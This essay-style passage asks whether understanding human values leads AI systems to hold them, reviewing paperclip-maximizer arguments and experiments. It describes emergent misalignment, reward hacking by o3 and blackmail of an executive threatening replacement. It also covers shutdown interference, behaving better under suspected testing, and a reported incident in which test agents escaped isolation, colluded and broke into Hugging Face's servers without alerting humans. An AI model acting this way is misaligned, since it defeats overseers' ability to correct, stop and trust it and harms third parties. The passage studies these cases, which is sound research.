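Broad competence therefore seems to require many considerations, but a mind can have many considerations and few final values. A politician who wants only to win the next election has to think about drains, pensions and football because voters care about them, and she would stop thinking about drains if voters stopped caring.

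Heylighen's own account of evolution has a similar structure. He calls fitness the "guiding value" that all of an organism's selectors implement, so natural selection produced thousands of filters from a single standard. However, animals don't consult that standard when they act. People use contraception, and they like sweet things for their own sake, although that liking began as a means to fitness.

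This gives the critic a better argument than the frame problem does. A machine that learns its filters may come to value what they pick out. If it learned to keep the night engineer contented because contented engineers approve orders, it might end up wanting her to be contented. But it might just as easily end up wanting large piles of steel, so a machine could become competent by acquiring many values without acquiring ours.

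### Taking orders too literally

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a paperclip maximizer would fail long before it had any power. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Organizations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has done well with less important ones. Any system that lacked common sense or took commands too literally would therefore fail the early tests.

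This argument is about how people adopt technology, so it bears on how likely a paperclip disaster is, not on whether a competent mind could have a narrow goal. It is convincing about a robot that doesn't know it should pay, but less so about one that knows what its owner wants and is waiting for a chance to do something else.

Suppose developers test 100 systems. Sixty have the goal the developers intended, 20 take instructions too literally, and 20 understand their instructions but have some other goal. The tests catch all 20 of the over-literal systems. The 20 with another goal predict that stealing would end the trial, so they pay for the paperclips and pass. They now make up 25 per cent of the 80 remaining systems, up from 20 per cent at the start.

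Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this. They acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but consider deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can inspect a system's inner workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and put safeguards outside the system. If these methods caught 15 of the 20 deceivers, only 5 of the remaining 65 systems, or about 8 per cent, would have another goal. This is a reasonable answer, but protection now depends on the developers' skill at detection rather than on the system's lack of common sense.

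Narayanan and Kapoor also expect agents trained to maximize a single objective over a long period to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings. They mention a boat-racing program that never finished the race because it circled endlessly, hitting the same targets for points. But its training had rewarded points, and it was good at scoring them. The example shows that designers can choose the wrong objective, but it doesn't show that a system with a single objective would be bad at achieving it, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to have proved that. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero and that further research could tell us.

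### Misreading and indifference

A machine may misunderstand what its owner wants, or understand it but have no motivation to do it. Suppose a factory owner tells a paperclip machine to make as many paperclips as it can, and it starts melting down the forklifts. If it had misunderstood her, it would stop when she explained what she meant. But if it understood her and was indifferent to her wishes, it would learn from her explanation only that she had noticed. A more intelligent machine is less likely to misunderstand its owner, but it is also harder to catch if it is indifferent.

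Critics often argue that a highly intelligent machine would not be indifferent to an absurd misreading of its goal. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore discusses a machine that is told to maximize human pleasure and decides to put everybody on a dopamine drip. He thinks this machine is incoherent because, if it is clever enough to be unstoppable, it must know that its concepts are imprecise and its reasoning sometimes goes wrong. Yet when its programmers tell it that the drip is an obvious mistake, it carries on as if it couldn't be wrong. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He adds that a machine that ignored such evidence would have done so throughout its development, and could hardly have become superintelligent.

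He stresses that his argument assumes nothing about human morality. It is about consistency, so it would apply to a machine with any set of values.

A commenter on Loosemore's essay replied by distinguishing the definition of benevolence that the programmers wrote into the machine, B001, from the one they had in mind, B002. The machine maximizes B001 and may well discover that people meant B002. It would then have found a mistake in the programmers' work, but not necessarily in its own reasoning, because the dopamine drip may be the best way to maximize B001.

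Loosemore dismissed this reply as the standard line, which he said his essay had already refuted. But a machine's belief that it can be wrong is a belief about its conclusions. A fallible machine has good reason to check whether the drip would produce as much B001 as it expects, but no amount of checking will give it a reason to prefer B002 unless it already cares what its programmers meant.

Designers could make an AI care about what they intended. Loosemore suggests "checking code" that consults the programmers whenever a plan might conflict with those intentions. Yudkowsky had worried that a machine with such code might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asks why it wouldn't consult them about the rewiring first. This reply is fair if the check covers every action and takes priority over the machine's other goals. But the machine would then consult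 its programmers because someone gave the check priority, and a machine without that priority could be equally intelligent.

Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how a safeguard can fail even when it isn't misunderstood. Its Outcome Pump is an imaginary device that brings about whatever future scores highest on a function the user has set. The device has a Regret Button and avoids futures in which the user presses it. A burning beam falls and crushes the user as he reaches for the button, so he never presses it and this future scores very well. In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky explained that the story is about what a superintelligence would want, not about what it could predict or understand.

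The designers of a superintelligence could tell it to do what they mean, but they would first have to make it care about their meaning, and do so before it was clever enough to help them. Mitchell recalls in Quanta Magazine that an old computer she learned to program on had a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". When she made an error, the command tried to work out what she had intended. It succeeded surprisingly often, but programmers had to build it first.

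This difficulty is smaller for language models. They learn from text what people mean by "be helpful" before developers train them to follow instructions, so developers can build on that understanding instead of defining helpfulness in code. But this understanding doesn't determine what goal the model acquires in later training. The goal might be to help people, or to get high marks from whoever rates its answers.

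### What human text can supply

Loosemore expected intelligent machines to satisfy many weak constraints at once, much as brains do, instead of following a few explicit goals. He said that nobody had built a human-level system of the logical kind that worries people, while about seven billion people were working examples of the other kind. Language models are closer to the kind he favoured. Their tendencies to choose one thing over another are spread over billions of learned numbers, and nobody wrote a single goal into them.

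Heylighen may therefore be right about language models, even though the frame problem doesn't rule out a paperclip maximizer. If a model chooses each step partly because decent people would find it acceptable, human values influence its choices, so it holds those values to some degree. It would have picked them up from the same text as its skills, so this explanation doesn't require that understanding human values makes a machine care about them. This is a reason to doubt that machines trained on human writing will have goals as alien as paperclips, but it may not apply to intelligent machines made in other ways.

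Even this approach has limits, because a likely continuation isn't always a good one. The most plausible next page of a thriller, for example, may be a plan for a murder. Heylighen accepts that developers need to add guardrails. He imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by looking for incriminating evidence to blackmail the user's boss. This AI would know a great deal about people and have a helpful goal, but its values wouldn't have ruled out blackmail.

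A model may also be able to describe a value without noticing when it matters. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. When asked explicitly about dignity, the chatbots gave correct textbook answers. In scenarios where a value was at stake but the question didn't mention it, they nearly always missed it. Those chatbots are now old and the test used only a handful of prompts, so it is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that a system can learn the words for a value from text before it learns to apply the value.

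Inventiveness is another difficulty for Heylighen, who predicts that forcing a language model to pursue a single measure would make it less creative and less intelligent. That may be true of a crude measure, but AlphaGo became more creative by human standards when it pursued the single measure of winning. In 2016, it played a celebrated move that, by its own estimate, a human would have chosen about once in 10,000 games. It found the move because it selected moves for their chance of winning as well as their plausibility. The more developers reward a system for solutions that work, the less it has to depend on what people would think of.

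The values in old texts can also fail to cover new situations. *The Specification Trap* argues that AI systems change the world people wrote those values for. When millions of people write with AI, for example, honesty raises questions about authorship that hardly existed before. A machine that ran a factory using unheard-of techniques would raise stranger questions, and the acceptable answer might not be a likely continuation of anything people have written.

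Heylighen himself describes how a machine could become both competent and hostile to human interests. He warns against giving AI agents the power to replicate. If the copies varied, selection would favour those that were best at replicating, and they might compete with people for electricity. Such agents would have many filters for picking out what was relevant, but the filters would have evolved to help them replicate, and concern for people would survive among them only if it also helped them replicate.

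## What current AI systems show

For decades, nobody could test whether understanding people would lead a machine to give up a narrow goal, because no machine understood people well. Language models now understand people well enough for experiments to provide evidence on the question.

If a system reliably knew what people would condemn and did it anyway to finish a task, that would be strong evidence against the view that understanding must produce concern strong enough to change behavior. Testing the more cautious claim requires knowing how often these systems act badly and whether they do so less as they understand more. The best evidence for the critic would be a model that gave up a useful plan because it would hurt somebody, although nobody had trained the model to avoid hurting people.

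Such evidence is hard to find, because developers train almost every model the public uses to be helpful and harmless. When a chatbot refuses to help poison someone, we can't easily tell whether it refused because of its understanding of the victim or because of its training. Bad conduct is also hard to interpret, because a model may have misread its instructions, followed one at the expense of another, or treated the situation as a game. The most useful experiments therefore hold a model's understanding roughly constant and change something else.

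### How well models predict people

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained an existing language model on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, the trained model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training data more accurately than psychologists' own models did in nearly every experiment. It still predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

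Critics doubt that Centaur tells us much about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step toward a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think and would probably fit any sufficiently regular data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that we can't tell a system that thinks as people do from one that doesn't by comparing only their outputs.

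These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of human thought. They matter less to the night engineer, because a machine that can predict when she will reach for the switch is dangerous whatever its method. They also support the paperclip story a little, since a machine that predicts us without thinking as we do is less likely to feel as we do. But a critic of that story could fairly say that Centaur doesn't understand anyone, and so can't show what understanding leads to.

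Other tests measure understanding more directly. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave 1,907 people and several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, a set of tests about false beliefs, hints, irony and social blunders. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on most of them. It did worse at recognizing blunders, apparently because it tended not to give a definite answer rather than because it couldn't work out what the characters knew. A year earlier, Tomer Ullman had shown that an older model could fail such puzzles after trivial changes, like making a mislabelled bag transparent. High scores on familiar puzzles may therefore overstate how well a model understands people.

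Models also give moral advice that people approve of. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. The ratings show that the model could predict what people would judge to be good advice, though not that the advice was right. Predicting such judgments is what understanding a value means here. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o.

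### Pre-training and post-training

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, *pre-training*, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. To predict text in which a swindler reassures a widow, it has to learn how swindlers talk and what widows worry about. It learns equally well how an honest adviser would talk to her, and at this stage it will continue either kind of text.

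In *post-training*, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, or on tasks that a program can score. *Desired behaviors* quotes Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who explain that developers need this stage because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Post-training changes which voices the model tends to adopt from the many in its earlier training text. Training on a small, specialized set of examples is called *fine-tuning*.

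This division allows something like a controlled test, in which researchers copy one model and train the copies differently. The copies start with the same knowledge of people. If that knowledge made a model care about people, all the copies should treat people fairly well, or at least resist training that pushes them the other way. If their conduct instead follows the later training, a model can use the same knowledge for very different ends.

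The test is imperfect because later training may damage a model's knowledge as well as change its conduct, and because most experiments start from a model that has already had some post-training. It still gives better evidence than we have about people, since nobody can copy a child and raise the copies in different homes.

### Narrow training that changed broad conduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that the model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

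Betley and colleagues also trained a copy on the same flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misconduct disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the result. The misconduct apparently depended on what the examples implied about an assistant that would hand over such code without a good reason.

Those who hold the opposing view can point out that GPT-4o's knowledge of human values didn't protect it. Training on a few thousand examples about code was enough to change how it treated people, and it had to know what people find monstrous to produce monstrous answers so readily. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the rate of such answers was about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for its successor, GPT-4.1.

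The critic can reply that values in a language model seem to be connected, since training one bad habit changed much of the model's conduct. It may therefore be hard to give a model a single alien goal and leave everything else as it was. If bad conduct spreads this way, good conduct may too, and training a model to be kind in many ordinary situations might well make it kind in unfamiliar ones.

Some evidence suggests that a model can retain its understanding of a value even as its behaviour gets worse. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Before this training, the researchers had found a pattern in the model's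 internal activity that made its answers more honest. Adding the same pattern to the fine-tuned model raised its honesty score to between 74 and 80 per cent, depending on the method, and reduced its rate of misaligned answers to between 20 and 25 per cent.

The old pattern for honesty still worked in the altered model, as we would expect if the training had changed how much honesty influenced the answers rather than whether the model could represent it. The experiment doesn't prove this, because a pattern that makes answers more honest isn't the same thing as an understanding of honesty, and at least a fifth of the answers remained misaligned.

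In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Lists of numbers can hardly have taught the second model anything about people, so its conduct changed without any obvious change in what it understood about them.

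### Why the misconduct spreads

Nadaf thinks that fine-tuning draws on a character the model has already learned to represent. He had a 14-billion-parameter model process the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the differences in its internal activity. The differences shared a component across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked that component during harmful fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers was 0 instead of 27.7 per cent. When he added it to a model without harmful training, the rate rose as high as 45.4 per cent.

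If he is right, the model had learned from text what reckless people are like, and further training led it to behave like one. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and all his results come from one fairly small model. When he repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code, the educational versions gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent misaligned answers, slightly worse than the 1.8 to 5.2 per cent from the insecure versions.

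In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each of 822 test questions was to the harmful training examples. After training, the questions most like the examples drew the most evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between a question's distance from the examples and the evilness of the answers across twelve combinations of model and training data. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the effect even though the content stayed the same. When the researchers only told a model to act evil, its answers did not show this pattern.

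In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict its alignment scores afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight kinds of misconduct and shows that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can differ in what they do wrong.

This weakens the critic's hope that a model's values all change together. If the effects of training fade as situations become less like the training examples, kindness learned in ordinary conversation may also fade when a model runs a factory with unheard-of techniques. But the findings don't support the paperclip story either. The models became worse in some situations but not others, and none acquired a single goal that it pursued everywhere.

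### Knowing the rule and breaking it

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has documented the clearest cases of a model understanding a norm and acting against it. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on programming and research tasks, getting high scores without doing the work. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks. On another set, where it could see exactly how the scoring worked, it cheated in about 30 per cent of runs or more, including every run of one task.

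After one such run, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan was what the user intended, and the model answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently said that the cheating was acceptable, so not every case was a knowing violation.

Telling o3 to solve one of METR's tasks in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. These results are some evidence against the idea that o3 knew the norm but didn't have it in mind while working, much as psychopathic offenders can take another person's perspective when asked but do it less automatically. The people who had tried METR's tasks could earn money for good scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

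If o3 had misunderstood the user, telling it not to cheat should have helped. METR suggests that training had rewarded high scores regardless of how the model got them. Such training could have made o3 pursue high scores even when it understood that users wanted something else.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied more serious misconduct in 2025. It gave sixteen models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive meant to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 12 per cent. Models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead.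 Instructions not to do such things made blackmail less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account, which attributes the misconduct to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. In the same account, Anthropic says it knew of no such cases in real use at the time. The scenario left the models few ways to keep their position except blackmail, so the rates are evidence of what models may do when they have few other options, not of how often they do it in real use.

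The nonprofit Palisade Research tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. While working through simple mathematics problems, a model was told that its computer would shut down before it could finish. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown, while others rarely or never did. Some interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly instructed not to.

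Responding to an early version of this study, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that its instructions were ambiguous. The models were told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped interfering.

This behavior fits a system that has misunderstood, not one that is indifferent. Misunderstanding probably explains much of what Palisade first saw, but not the high rates of shutdown resistance that some models maintained under explicit instructions. Wording still mattered in odd ways. For example, models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it appeared in the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user, which looks more like uneven training than a stable preference for staying on.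 The models resembled the agent in the off-switch game whose goal was to complete its action, except that someone had assigned the models their action.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into practice programs through one specified weakness. According to the test's creators, 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

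Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined around 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Most of the agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could pass tasks they believed to be impossible. An AI system sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, and an agent could have several:

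| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents often wrote that the attack went beyond what they had permission to do, and the investigators found none that concluded it was part of the test. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Across all the records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

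The norm did affect what some agents did. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea when a fourth objected that this would manipulate someone outside the test. These cases are consistent with a system holding a value weakly, so that the value changes small choices but not the main one.

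Wijk and colleagues warn that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and had no time to check the table in detail. One of the two models involved in the attack also did the analysis. They also say that training to cooperate with other agents might explain why so many followed requests from the group. Still, the incident is harder to dismiss than Anthropic's blackmail scenario, because the company and the break-in were real. METR (2026) now sorts such incidents partly by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted, which distinguishes indifference from misunderstanding.

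### Models that decline harmful means

Refusals are far more common than incidents like these, and they deserve the same attention. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that language models' moral understanding weakens the usual reasons for expecting catastrophe. He points out that even if power would help agents reach many different goals, it doesn't follow that many of them would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

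A slight flaw in an AI's values wouldn't make it a threat to humanity. A machine that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad argues that a threatening AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighed everybody's future.

Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives tumours to every living person to speed up its trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same aim and asked whether it would do this. It refused at once, because the purpose was to save lives and prevent suffering. Thorstad thinks a system that understands instructions this well is much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal than the simple programs in older examples. One of those programs learned to collect keys in a game when it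 should have been opening chests, and any current model can explain why that is a mistake. Heylighen predicts with similar confidence that a language model would never propose making paperclips out of people.

Thorstad only asked GPT-4o what it would do. METR found that models can explain why cheating is wrong, claim they would never do it, and then cheat. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood why infecting people would be terrible, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do on the thousandth step of a long task, with a score to reach and no user watching.

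Thorstad's argument, however, requires only that models' faults fall well short of what would cause a catastrophe, and so far they do. METR called the cheating it had seen in 2025 "relatively benign". On its larger set of tasks, it detected cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs. Rare faults add up when people use a system often. At that rate, if runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is about even (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50). But occasionally cheating on a test is still far less serious than sacrificing humanity for a score.

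Thorstad also criticizes a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues, similar to Tarsney's, that an agent would avoid shutdown under most ways of shuffling the values it assigns to outcomes. Thorstad replies that we can learn little from this about any agent with a real upbringing. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. He expects a capable machine with reasonably good training to be similarly far from disaster.

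Emergent misalignment makes this less reassuring for machines. A modest amount of fine-tuning moved GPT-4o from ordinary helpfulness to praising dictators, so a language model's values may be easier to change than an adult human's. Researchers usually chose the harmful examples on purpose, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also lists cases in which the misconduct came from cheating during training or from bad data included by accident.

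### The debate about earlier warnings

In October 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people should revise some older warnings about AI in light of language models. Writers at MIRI had long stressed how complicated human values are and suggested that nobody could write down a function that scores outcomes as people would. Barnett observed that GPT-4 could already score outcomes this way fairly well. It gave sensible answers when someone described an outcome and asked how good it was, and developers could use those answers to train or supervise other systems. He concluded that this part of the problem was easier than the warnings had implied.

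Yudkowsky and others replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Yudkowsky made the same point in a later note on his story about the Outcome Pump. Barnett answered that he had never accused them of predicting that AI wouldn't understand human values. He had argued that people now had a usable statement of those values that they could inspect and build on, which is more than having an AI that understands them privately.

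Both seem to be partly right. Designers could not have used the understanding inside a machine they had not yet built, but they can use a model that answers their questions. They could have it check each of the paperclip machine's plans and reject any that people would find horrible. But a check that works on ordinary plans may fail against a machine that searches for plans the check wrongly approves. Suppose the model approves one in every 10,000 horrible plans. A machine that submits ten horrible plans will almost certainly get none approved, but one that submits a million will get about a hundred approved and can then choose the one that yields the most paperclips.

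Neither side in this debate relied on the critic's third premise, that understanding values leads to holding them. Barnett thought the models' understanding would help designers give a machine good goals. This supports the weakest version of the critic's claim, that careful people can avoid building a machine that combines understanding with a narrow goal. It gives no reason to expect that the machine would improve without their help.

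### Role-play, tests and final goals

A language model that blackmails a fictional executive may be continuing a story. It has learned from many novels and films in which a computer turns on its masters, and Anthropic's scenario resembles them. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether the model wants to survive. The role-play explanation is less comforting when the model controls a real email account, because a real executive would receive the same threat. It also doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident well, since the agents weren't playing a part in a story and some of them noted that the security breach was real.

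Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the trials where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was an evaluation. It may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. But the researchers didn't control what it believed in each trial, so something else, such as more careful reasoning, may have led to both the suspicion and the restraint.

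This uncertainty weakens the evidence for both sides. If a model treats strange tasks as puzzles in which any method is allowed, its cheating is a poor guide to what it would do when it mattered. METR admits that even its version with real-world consequences probably looked contrived to o3. If a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, its refusals are a poor guide too, including the one that reassured Thorstad.

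It isn't clear that any of these systems has a final goal. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. Its cheating there looks like a habit carried over from training, and a habit needn't serve a goal. The misconduct in these experiments also appears or disappears depending on how a prompt is worded, whereas a paperclip maximizer would pursue paperclips regardless of the wording.

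These systems are therefore a better test of the critic's third and fourth premises than of the paperclip story itself. They show that a system can know what people value and act against it, even without a single overriding aim. They can't show whether a system with such an aim would keep it after long reflection.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident sometimes put their narrow task aside. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One went ahead after noting that it would never see the benefit. These agents give some support to critics who expect broader concerns to override a narrow goal, but their concern was for other agents' attempts to cheat, and it led them further into the servers of people whose wishes they understood.
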